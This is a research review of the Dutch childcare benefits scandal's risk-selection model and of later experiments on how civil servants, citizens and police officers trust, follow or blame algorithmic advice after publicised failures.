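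The breakdown also shows that officials often stopped benefits without sending a required reminder. By law, they had to send a letter asking for information, then a reminder, and could stop the payments only after the reminder's deadline had passed. Among the 100 sampled childcare benefits that caseworkers stopped after the model selected them, 88 applicants had not replied fully to the letter, and staff sent a reminder to six of them. In the comparison group, 53 had not replied fully and six received a reminder. In some procedures, the agency had combined the reminder with the decision to stop the benefit.

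Objections roughly indicate how many of these decisions were wrong. Of the 100 people whose childcare benefit stopped after selection by the model, 30 objected or asked for a review, and 21 succeeded. In the comparison group, 16 did so and 10 succeeded. This might mean that caseworkers made more mistakes in the model's cases, but among people whose cases had other outcomes, more succeeded in the comparison group. Some people may also have succeeded because they sent documents the caseworker had not seen. In each group, at least a tenth of the sampled stops were successfully challenged, and many people never challenged theirs.

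None of this directly measures diligence, because the agency chose not to reassess the decisions, arguing that the law and the available information had changed too much. The study can show whether a caseworker sent a reminder, but not whether they recognised that an application was correct.

### Unequal selection and equal treatment

The parliamentary inquiry judged the model much more harshly than the agency did. It found that the model had treated people unequally and stigmatised them by repeatedly selecting people without Dutch nationality, people on low incomes and single mothers. The agency had also shared these people's scores with other departments and used the scores in joint projects with other authorities.

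The 2022 analysis of the model's results supports the inquiry's account of who was selected.

| Average for childcare benefit | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |

For rent benefit, 31% of those selected did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 7% of all recipients. In both schemes, foreign nationals were roughly six times as likely to be selected as Dutch nationals. The nationality indicator alone may not explain the whole difference, because foreign nationals also differed from Dutch nationals in income, household and other indicators. One of these was the age of a person's citizen service number, which was used partly to show how long they had lived in the Netherlands.

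The inquiry and the file study can both be right, because they examined different stages. Suppose caseworkers cut the benefit in 65% of the files they checked, whatever the applicant's nationality. If foreign nationals faced six times as many checks, they would suffer six times as many cuts. Equal treatment by caseworkers cannot make up for unfair selection, and it does little good if they treat everyone too harshly.

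The inquiry and the ministry disagree about whether the indicators had a sound statistical basis. The ministry said that staff had tested them in 2013 and kept only those that predicted incorrect applications. The inquiry found that nobody had tested in advance whether they were valid and reliable signs of fraud. Part of the disagreement arises because the agency designed the model to find errors but also used it against fraud. An indicator that predicts mistakes on a form may reveal nothing about dishonesty.

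The inquiry could not rebuild the model to settle the matter, because the ministry did not supply the model, its inputs or the results of its monthly runs. But the inquiry did obtain a 2016 presentation in which Deloitte warned that the agency was not updating the model regularly and did not properly understand its risk scores. The committee did not investigate whether officials had used nationality in order to discriminate.

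### Two lessons for officials

An official could conclude from the scandal that risk models are dangerous. The model singled out poor families and foreign nationals, its designers had hardly considered discrimination, and the people who received its files did not know why those files had been selected. An official who drew this conclusion might distrust the next tool from the start. That distrust would have some basis for selection tools like this one, because a caseworker who sees only the selected files cannot notice that the selection is unfair.

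The scandal also gives officials reason to distrust strict rules and their own practice. Caseworkers stopped benefits without sending a reminder and decided whom to flag for future checks, and the law as they applied it turned small mistakes into large debts. Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, likewise trace the faulty decisions to radical changes in officials' work. They contrast the Dutch case with an automated fraud system in Michigan, where the state dismissed about a third of the unemployment agency's staff who dealt directly with citizens.

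The second lesson fits the evidence on individual decisions better. A caseworker who checked every application carefully would still have ruined some families if they believed that a small unpaid contribution cancelled the whole benefit. A phone call, a reminder or a proportionate reading of the law might have helped those families. More scepticism about the score would not have helped, because the caseworker normally did not see it.

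But officials could not always act on such doubts. The inquiry quotes an internal memo from 2009 about staff who sensed that something was wrong in a case but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. The memo came from a team looking into fraud, so some of the staff may have suspected the applicant rather than the rules.

The two lessons could be hard to tell apart in an agency's statistics. An official who distrusts models and one who distrusts strict rules would both cut fewer of the benefits that a model had selected. But only the official who distrusts strict rules would also become more lenient with applications that arrived by chance or through a colleague's tip.

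## The 2021 experiment on Dutch civil servants

Between 2 and 22 February 2021, 1,345 Dutch civil servants completed an online experiment about following advice from an algorithm. The government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal less than three weeks before the experiment began. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) compares the results with those of two similar experiments on Dutch citizens from early 2020. The civil servants were less willing to follow an algorithm than human experts, whereas the citizens had treated the two alike. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this reluctance mainly to the scandal.

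The researchers ran the experiment because their journal's reviewers had asked them to repeat the research with real officials, not because they wanted to study a scandal. The affair came to a head while they were preparing the survey. They expected it to influence the answers but went ahead because they thought the results would still be informative. However, they had registered predictions in advance only for the citizen studies, and had predicted that people would follow algorithms more readily than they would follow experts. They used the scandal to explain results that pointed in the opposite direction.

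### Choosing which teacher loses her job

Participants imagined that they had joined the board of a secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial year but could keep only two, so participants had to recommend whose contract not to renew. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The civil servants saw these profiles:

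| Teacher | Written evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verhagen or El Amrani, chemistry | Excellent teaching, very good exam results, popular with colleagues, students and parents | 4 |
| Jansen, biology | Exam results slightly below average, but motivated and improving | 6 |
| Den Heijer, physics | Exam results far below average, little motivation or progress, not up to the school's standards | 8 |

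Anyone who followed the score therefore recommended dropping the teacher with the best evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based the scenario on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who had a good record but lost her job because of an algorithmic score.

Half the participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the method had proved 95% accurate. Earlier studies had usually compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so they could not show whether people were responding to the algorithm or would have followed any expert's advice.

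The name of the teacher with the lowest score also varied at random. She was called either Verhagen, a typical Dutch name, or El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes.

The first citizen study used only Dutch names. In both citizen studies, some participants saw a milder conflict, in which the teacher with the mixed evaluation had the lowest score. This made little difference to the results.

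Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens could face such a decision. It was probably less familiar to the civil servants, who worked for ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, the armed forces and the police. The evidence comes from officials, but it concerns a single hypothetical decision, not their use of a tool at work.

### What citizens and civil servants decided

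| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the human experts' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio, algorithm compared with experts (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
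| Followed the score when the teacher had a Dutch name | all names Dutch | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score when she had a Moroccan-Dutch name | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Odds ratio, Moroccan-Dutch compared with Dutch name (95% interval) | not tested | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.54 means the odds of following the score were about half as high with the algorithm as with the experts. The comparisons of names include only the 792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent.

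In the two citizen studies combined, 11.1% of citizens followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by asking whether people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert, and they conclude that there was none. But if automation bias means following a tool despite contrary evidence, about one citizen in nine showed it.

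That is still far less than in Skitka's flight simulator, where students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people trust automation more in fields such as aviation, where they have long used reliable systems. Checking also took more effort in the simulator, because students had to read a gauge while steering. In the teacher experiment, the contrary evidence stood next to the score, and participants had only one decision to make. The teacher experiment therefore measured how people weigh contrary evidence, but not whether they would look for it.

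Among the civil servants, about 32 of the 662 who received the algorithm's score followed it, compared with about 59 of the 683 who received the experts' score. Adherence was a little over half as high with the algorithm, but the gap is only 3.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 6.5), or about four officials in every 100. Among those who received the algorithm's score, slightly more chose the teacher with the mixed evaluation (6.0%) than the one with the lowest score (4.8%), so the score seems to have had very little influence.

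Careless answers do not explain the gap. The panel's operator did not want an attention check, but participants later answered questions about what they had read. Among the 1,074 who remembered both the source of the scores and their chosen teacher's score, the odds ratio was 0.48, slightly further from 1 than in the full sample.

### The argument that the scandal was responsible

Many of the civil servants clearly knew about the scandal. Some 63% said they already knew that public organisations used algorithms. When asked for an example, 33% of all participants named the scandal, and many of them criticised it without being asked for an opinion.

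The survey had not mentioned the affair, but just before the question about familiarity, it had steered participants towards the subject by having them complete the sentence "Government decisions based on algorithms can be unfair, because…". The answers show that many participants could easily recall the scandal, but not that they were thinking of it when they chose a teacher several questions earlier.

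Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret the overall gap as a response to the scandal. Their main evidence is that among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public organisations used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If civil servants had simply distrusted all algorithms, this group should have shown a clear gap too.

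Two other results fit this interpretation. In the citizen studies, 21% of the participants who received the algorithm's score already knew about government algorithms, and they were about as likely as the others to follow the score. Knowing about such algorithms was therefore not linked to scepticism in early 2020, although the estimate is imprecise.

Civil servants followed human experts only slightly less often than citizens had (8.6% compared with 10.5%), but followed the algorithm less than half as often (4.8% compared with 11.1%). General wariness of outside advice would probably have reduced both figures by similar proportions. Citizens had followed the algorithm about 0.6 percentage points more often than the experts, while civil servants followed it about 3.8 points less often. The difference between these gaps is about 4.4 points, with a standard error of about 2, so it is probably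 real, whatever caused it.

### How much the unfamiliar respondents can show

Testing whether familiarity matters requires comparing the gap among unfamiliar respondents with the gap among familiar ones. A significant gap in the whole sample but not among unfamiliar respondents does not show that it does, because the smaller group gives a less precise estimate and its gap could be the same size as everyone else's.

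Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do not give percentages for the 847 familiar respondents, but subtraction gives rough estimates. If about half the unfamiliar respondents received each kind of advice, then about 3.5% of the familiar respondents followed the algorithm and 8.5% followed the experts. The gap is 5 points, compared with 2 points among unfamiliar respondents. By this calculation, which does not appear in the article, the two gaps differ by about 3 points, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

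A formal test in the article's supplement supports this estimate. The odds ratio for the algorithm compared with the experts was 0.77 among unfamiliar respondents and about half that among familiar ones. The 95% interval for the ratio between these two odds ratios runs from 0.20 to 1.24, which includes 1, the value if familiarity made no difference (p = 0.14).

The sample was too small to show whether the scandal was a cause, so this is not evidence against that explanation. Even if the unfamiliar respondents had treated the algorithm and the experts alike, the two gaps would have differed by only about 5 points, less than twice the standard error.

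A larger sample would not have solved every problem, because the experiment did not randomly assign familiarity with the scandal. People who already distrusted algorithms may have paid more attention to news about them. Familiar respondents may also have done different work or had different experience with government software.

Almost all the unfamiliar respondents must also have heard of the scandal, since the government had just resigned over it, even if they did not know that an algorithm was involved. Comparing the two groups might show whether knowing about the algorithm's role mattered, but it cannot show how the scandal as a whole affected officials.

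### Citizens as a baseline for officials

Nobody had run the experiment on civil servants before the scandal, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had to use citizens as their baseline. Officials and citizens may differ for reasons other than the scandal. The military cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?*, for example, were better than the public at judging when to rely on an algorithm, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to the cadets' education and training.

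The Dutch civil servants also read the task more carefully than the citizens did. More than 90% later remembered the score of the teacher they had chosen, compared with 71–77% of citizens. The real difference may be larger, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had already excluded citizens who rushed or failed an attention check (305 of 910 in the first study and 318 of 1,222 in the second) but had excluded no civil servants for these reasons.

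More careful reading could explain why civil servants followed the scores less often overall, but it does not easily explain why they treated the algorithm's scores differently from the experts'. Some of them, though, may have become wary of government software through their work, long before the scandal.

The sample also differed from the civil service as a whole. Participants had signed up for a government-owned survey panel, and 41% of those invited took part. Their average age was 55, compared with 46 in the Dutch civil service and 47 among the citizens. Women made up 28.5% of the sample, compared with 42% of the service, and 71% of the sample had higher education, compared with 50% of the service.

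Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that the gap between the algorithm and the experts did not vary significantly with age, sex or education, and concluded that a more representative sample would probably have given similar results. They are too confident, because their estimates are imprecise. The gap tended to be wider among older civil servants. Taken at face value, their figures imply an odds ratio of about 0.7 for civil servants of average age, compared with 0.54 for the sample. Age is still unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the gap did not tend to widen with age among citizens.

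Timing also complicates the comparison, because the benefits affair had been in the news for more than a year when the citizens took part. If the affair had already made them more sceptical, comparing them with the civil servants would understate its effect. But the data protection authority had not yet published its findings about the risk classification model, so people had less reason to connect the affair with algorithms.

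A lot else happened between the citizen studies and February 2021. For example, the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 may have made officials think more about racial discrimination. Repeating the experiment with citizens in February 2021 would have helped separate the effects of that period from the differences between citizens and officials. It still could not have isolated the scandal's effect, because both groups had lived through the scandal.

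### How participants treated the Moroccan-Dutch teacher

The results for the teacher's name could be read as evidence that the scandal reduced discrimination. Citizens followed the low score more often when the teacher was called El Amrani than when the teacher had a Dutch name, while civil servants followed it less often. The two groups treated the teacher with the Dutch name almost identically (8.6% and 8.3%), so they differed almost entirely in how they treated El Amrani.

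The picture is less clear when broken down by the source of the score.

| Followed the score | Algorithm, Dutch name | Algorithm, Moroccan-Dutch name | Experts, Dutch name | Experts, Moroccan-Dutch name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, March 2020 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among citizens, the name made a difference of almost 7 points when human experts had produced the score, but only 1 point when the algorithm had produced it. The gap between these effects could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurred with both kinds of advice. But their results for the algorithm alone provide hardly any evidence of selective adherence, so there may have been little for the scandal to remove.

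The overall result for citizens is also weak. It is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used because they had predicted the direction of the effect. An ordinary two-sided test gives p = 0.08. They also increased the sample from a planned 600 to about 800, as their registered plan allowed, and dropped some versions of the task after a first wave of answers. They disclosed all this, but such decisions make a borderline result less convincing.

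In the dropped versions, the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name did not always have the lowest score. Without those versions, the experiment cannot distinguish selective adherence from a readiness to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three reasons why civil servants did not repeat the citizens' pattern. One is that professional training had made the civil servants less prejudiced. The researchers doubt this, because many studies have found discrimination by highly educated officials. Those studies are a good reason not to assume that officials are free of prejudice, but they do not show how these civil servants would have answered a year earlier.

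Another possible explanation is that participants wanted to appear unprejudiced. Survey experiments often fail to detect discrimination, possibly for this reason. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that the problem may have been worse among civil servants, because their invitation came from a panel linked to the government. The survey was anonymous, but officials who had just seen the government resign over a discrimination scandal could easily guess which answers would seem prejudiced.

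The researchers prefer the third explanation, that the civil servants were sincerely reacting to the scandal. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can restrain racial bias when they are strongly motivated. A scandal could provide that motivation, but it could also strengthen the wish to look unprejudiced. A survey cannot show whether officials would behave the same way with real files when nobody seemed to be testing them.

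The civil servants were also less likely to recommend dropping the teacher with the lowest score when she had a Moroccan-Dutch name (30 of 600 cases) than when she had a Dutch name (50 of 603), although the rest of her file was identical. Checking the evidence more carefully would have protected both teachers, so the result looks more like an extra effort to avoid harming a member of a minority, whether out of conviction or concern about appearances. This result is less certain than the one for the algorithm. Among participants who remembered the source and the score correctly, the name effect was similar in size but no longer significant (p = 0.08).

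### More careful or only more distrustful

The experiment cannot show whether the civil servants had become more diligent, because the algorithm never gave the lowest score to the teacher with the worst evaluation. A diligent official would read the evaluations and override the score. An official who distrusted all algorithms would also override it, without judging whether it was right. To tell the two apart, researchers would also need cases in which the algorithm was right.

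A better test would include teachers with similar written evaluations and a score that correctly identified the weaker one. It would distinguish diligent officials, who would use the score, from sceptical ones, who would tend to ignore it. Giving the lowest score to a teacher whose evaluation was already the worst would not be enough, since participants could pick her without the score.

Overriding the score was not necessarily correct. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate but got no accuracy figure for the human resources officer, so someone who took the claim literally could defend following the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured whether people followed the advice, and because the teachers were invented, there was no later performance to show who was right.

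The gap between the algorithm and the experts seems to reflect scepticism about the algorithm more than careful checking. Both groups saw the same scores, evaluations and accuracy claim, so checking the files more carefully gave them no reason to treat the two sources differently. The gap also appeared when all three teachers had Dutch names (5.9% compared with 10.7%), so concern about ethnic discrimination in the case they were judging cannot fully explain it. If officials distrusted a tool for assessing teachers because an unrelated benefits model had failed, that would be algorithmic transference, the tendency to infer from one algorithm's failure that others will fail too.

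Some distrust of algorithms could be reasonable. A civil servant might think that consultants would notice special circumstances that an algorithm would miss, or doubt that anyone had tested the algorithm for discrimination. But these are judgments about algorithms in general, so they would also lead the civil servant to discount good algorithmic advice.

About 91% of the civil servants who received the algorithm's score remembered how their chosen teacher's written evaluation compared with the others, against 86% of those who received the experts' score. This might suggest closer checking, but the scandal probably did not cause the difference, because both citizen studies found a similar one of about 5 points, although it was not significant there. People who chose a teacher because of her evaluation would also remember it more easily, and more civil servants chose this way when the score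 came from an algorithm.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe the scandal as a textbook example of biased software combined with biased officials, and compare its victims to the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in their second study. But the Dutch caseworkers normally did not see the model's score, while everyone in the experiment did. The public also still knew little about the model. Participants could therefore have learned that government algorithms may discriminate, but they could hardly have learned how to recognise a wrong recommendation.

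In their next project, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to repeat the earlier experiment while holding a random group of participants accountable for their decisions. This design can test whether accountability reduces selective adherence. A scandal can't test this as cleanly, because it may change officials' accountability, their opinion of algorithms and their awareness of discrimination all at once.

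The civil servants took part only once, less than six weeks after the government resigned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge that they cannot tell how long any effect lasted, and they think people may defer to algorithms more as they gain experience with tools that work well. They tentatively conclude that public exposure of algorithmic failures can make civil servants more alert to bias, "at least in the short term".

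## Experiments since 2022 on news of failure, blame and reliance

The 2021 experiment could not separate the effect of the benefits scandal on Dutch civil servants from that of other events, because it did not randomly assign who learned of the scandal. Later experiments gave randomly chosen groups different accounts of a government failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 such studies with 3,724 participants. People who read about an algorithm's failure expected another agency's algorithm to fail too, while those who read about the same failure by a person were less inclined to expect it of another person. The researchers recruited members of the public, including one group of technology workers, but no officials.

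### News about a failed benefits algorithm

In the first study, participants read an article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, as in the real case the article was based on, and half read that a person had. Everyone then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

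| Study and topic | Participants | Rating after an algorithm's failure | Rating after a person's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 1b, social security | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c, benefit fraud checks | 202 people trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 2, unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

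The gap was about half a point in each of the first three studies, a small to moderate effect. It appeared in study 1b even though the article described Britain's Universal Credit system and participants then judged an algorithm in Arkansas. The technology workers showed the same gap as everyone else, and in study 2 the gap was no smaller among people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms.

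None of the studies included a group that read about no failure. They show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but without such a group they cannot show how much the news changed anyone's expectations. Some participants may already have thought algorithms more error-prone than people.

### Why the distrust spreads

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as all alike. Most people know that one clerk's carelessness is little evidence about the next clerk, but they are less aware of how algorithms differ. In study 2, participants rated algorithms doing this kind of work as more similar to each other than people doing it (5.60 compared with 4.46 on a seven-point scale). Statistically, perceived similarity accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the errors, so some may have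 been justifying their predictions.

Study 3 tested the explanation more directly. Some of its 403 participants read that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. Without this information, the ratings were 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If participants had simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, learning that algorithms differ should not have narrowed the gap. But the information was close to an instruction not to generalise, and some participants may have changed their answers without changing their minds.

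Adding a human overseer also removed the effect. In study 5, two groups read that Michigan's algorithm had miscalculated most disability benefits. One group then judged an Ohio algorithm that would make the final decision, and rated its chance of error at 5.39. The other judged an algorithm that would only assist the person making the final decision, and rated its chance of error at 4.30. That was no higher than the 4.60 that a third group gave a person after reading about a person's failure.

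Most decision tools in government assist officials, so this result could mean that a scandal does little to reduce the public's confidence in them. However, the scenario mentioned no check before the state allocated the benefits, only a later state review of the Michigan algorithm's calculations. Participants could reasonably think that an earlier human check would have prevented the failure. In the Dutch scandal, caseworkers had reviewed every application the model selected. No study in the series tested how people react to a failure that happened despite human review.

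Unlike a citizen who only hears that someone supervises a tool, an official who uses it knows how much time there is for each file and how often anyone finds a mistake. The participants in the 2021 experiment had the final say over their own recommendation but still followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human experts.

### What transference would mean for officials

If officials react like these participants, a scandal at one agency will reduce trust in sound tools at others. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an official working alone would be right in 75. If news from elsewhere leads the official to believe that the tool is right in only 70, they will rely on their own judgment and make 25 errors instead of 10.

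That example assumes that the official cannot tell from the file whether the advice is right. Where payslips or contracts can show whether it is, the same loss of confidence could be useful, because an official who expects more mistakes has more reason to look for them. Longoni and colleagues measured expectations, not decisions, so their results are consistent with either response.

The experiments did measure one intended action, applying for benefits or consumer protection. Participants who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply in their own state if it used an algorithm. Among 201 parents and expectant parents asked about family assistance, the average was 3.97 after an algorithm's failure and 2.93 after a person's, on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply. Citizens usually cannot choose who processes their claim, but they can decide not to claim. Officials who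 have lost confidence in a tool usually have to keep working with it, and can only override it more often or pay it less attention.

The experiments suggest that, as distinct from general training in AI, telling officials who built their tool, what data it uses and how it differs from the one in the news might stop unfounded distrust from spreading. The same message would be harmful if the tool had the same fault. For example, a benefits agency whose model also used nationality would have been wrong to reassure its staff in 2021 that their software came from another supplier.

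Warnings can lower trust even without a reported failure. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Stressing efficiency gains from AI raised their trust in government but reduced their sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that the systems were hard to understand, reverse or challenge.

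News of a failure also tends to leave out how well people had done the same job. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), an experiment on how fairness arguments affect managers, found that participants were more willing to recommend an algorithm if they could also see the status quo. This result concerns adoption, and neither experiment tested whether people became better at checking an algorithm's individual recommendations.

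### Whom the public blames

A scandal may also change what officials fear. Legal scholars have worried that officials will follow tools to protect themselves from blame. If a released defendant commits another crime, a judge who went against a high risk score will look reckless, while one who followed a low score can use it as an excuse. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested whether the American public assigns blame this way.

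In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had followed advice to grant probation or had overridden advice to imprison the defendant. The advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

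The first experiment used two samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. They also blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 6%. The difference between following and overriding was not significant, and neither was the difference between advice from software and advice from a person. Participants also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. A second experiment with 1,423 people found differences in the same direction that were too small to be significant.

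When the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than people with the least. When the judge followed it, people who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment assigned more blame. This view accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, although Ozer and colleagues caution that the estimate is not very robust.

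Other studies are less consistent. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by a person, and more responsible if the organisations had developed the algorithm themselves than if they had used an outside developer. By contrast, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. *The algorithm let them do it* covered courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, and found that AI advice reduced the perceived responsibility of a biased human decision-maker about as much as advice from a person did.

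The studies do not directly contradict each other, because they differ in country, in the kind of mistake and in whether they asked about an individual or an organisation. Together they suggest that a tool sometimes shields officials from blame, but that officials cannot count on it. But all of the studies measured the opinions of ordinary people. Most officials never face voters and have more to fear from a supervisor, an auditor or a court.

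### What a self-protective official would do

Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame. Let *p* be the chance that the tool's advice is wrong in a given case, *F* the blame for a mistake made by following it, and *O* the blame for a mistake made by overriding it. The expected blame is *p* × *F* for following the advice and (1 − *p*) × *O* for overriding it. The official should therefore override when *p* is greater than *O* / (*O* + *F*).

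If wrongly following the advice and wrongly overriding it attract equal blame, as Ozer and colleagues roughly found, the official does best by choosing whatever is more likely to be right, and so has a selfish reason to check the file. If a wrong override attracts three times as much blame, the official does best by following the advice until there is a 75% chance that it is wrong, which is the situation the legal scholars fear.

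*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) develops a formal model of a similar problem. In the model, decision-makers face an added penalty if they take a risky decision against a tool's safe recommendation and it turns out badly. As a result, they follow the tool too often. A judge might jail a defendant on the tool's advice, for example, despite having private information that the defendant is not dangerous. The paper proposes changing the tool so that it recommends the safe option less often and gives no recommendation when it is least certain.

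The decision that seems safest to an official may depend on the latest scandal. An official under pressure to stop fraud may feel safest cutting a doubtful benefit. After a government has fallen over wrongly accused families, paying it may seem safer. The chance of exposure matters as well as the amount of blame. Suppose both mistakes attract equal blame once exposed, but wrongful payments are exposed 30% of the time and wrongful cuts only 10%. A self-protective official would then dismiss a fraud flag only if it was at least 75% likely to be wrong. If a scandal raised the exposure of wrongful cuts to 60%, the official would dismiss any flag that was more than about 33% likely to be wrong.

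This official would override more flags after the scandal without having learned to recognise bad ones. Families would still benefit if wrongful cuts did much more harm than wrongful payments. If the tool instead warned of danger to children, the same official might respond to a child's death by cautiously following nearly every warning. Fear of blame could make officials override one tool more and another less, whereas transference would reduce trust in both.

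Ozer and colleagues tested only mistaken leniency, so their experiments don't show how people judge an official who wrongly punishes someone on a tool's advice, the mistake at the centre of the Dutch scandal. The finding that people dislike seeing a judge surrender their own judgment suggests that officials could also protect themselves by writing longer justifications for decisions they would have made anyway. An auditor might mistake the paperwork for better checking.

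Officials may also act on mistaken beliefs about blame. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions, in which a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to decide leniently in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame for a wrong decision to fall on the recommendation. The judges may also have found the recommendation informative, which would produce the same pattern.

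*Of rules and trust*, a master's thesis (Galdames, 2023), reports interviews with officials at Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to decide who is eligible for pensions and other benefits. Galdames expected the officials who felt most accountable to be the least favourable to algorithms, but they were the most favourable. This complicates the idea that fear of blame drives officials away from such systems. Galdames suggests that strict evaluations and audits gave these officials grounds for trusting systems they could not inspect themselves. If so, an official's reaction to a scandal may depend on whether they believe someone competent has audited their own tool. The evidence comes from staff at a benefits agency, but it covers only one organisation and relies on what officials said.

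### Dutch police officers and matching advice

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen 2023) tested Dutch police officers on a task close to their daily work. The researchers sent out the survey in the second week of May 2021, almost four months after the government resigned over the benefits scandal, and closed it on 3 June. They invited about 400 officers from four local departments, and 124 completed at least one scenario, giving 294 responses.

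Each scenario described a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. Officers saw a map with two places where they could wait to intercept the suspects, and a mock AI system recommended one. The researchers modelled the mock system on one that the Dutch police were developing. They had used interviews with officers to work out which location experienced police would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expected the suspects to escape by motorway. The system randomly recommended either the favoured location or the other one, and only some officers saw an explanation for the recommendation.

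Officers trusted the advice more when it matched professional judgment. On a seven-point scale, average trust in matching advice was 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one, compared with 4.73 and 4.98 for conflicting advice. After accounting for repeated answers from the same officer, trust was about 0.38 points higher for matching advice (95% interval 0.13–0.62), while explanations had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are less prone to automation bias than to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks.

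The pattern is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer picks the right location 70% of the time, the tool picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time. When they disagree, the tool is right only about 63% of the time. A rational officer would therefore trust matching advice more, though in this example the officer should still follow the tool when they disagree. The researchers could not identify a bias because the scenarios had no correct answer against which to measure the accuracy of the officers and the tool.

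The evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence about trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, a result that was only just significant (p = 0.045). At face value, this estimate implies that the 0.38-point gap in trust would raise the odds of following by only about 10%. Officers would often have chosen the favoured location without advice, so choosing it when the system recommended it does not show that they relied on the system. Selten and colleagues included a group that received no advice, which could have helped to separate reliance from existing preference, but they left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

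The experiment is at most suggestive evidence about the scandal's effect. The officers' average trust was above the middle of the scale even for conflicting advice, so they had not turned against algorithms in general. But the article does not discuss the scandal, and the experiment had no comparison from before January 2021 and no group that received the same advice from a colleague. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the officers trusted this system less than they would have a year earlier.

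The task also differed from the one in the teacher experiment, which could explain a milder reaction. The police tool suggested where to wait, while the score in the school scenario counted against a named person. An officer could easily see the suggestion as a practical aid and the score as the kind of judgment that had harmed families in the scandal.

### The missing repeat with officials

A limited search in December 2026 found no published repeat of the 2021 experiment with officials, in the Netherlands or elsewhere. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat announced a study that would come close, with a group held accountable for its decisions, but the search found only a conference abstract without results. The 2025 experiments on blame asked citizens about agencies and did not test officials' decisions.

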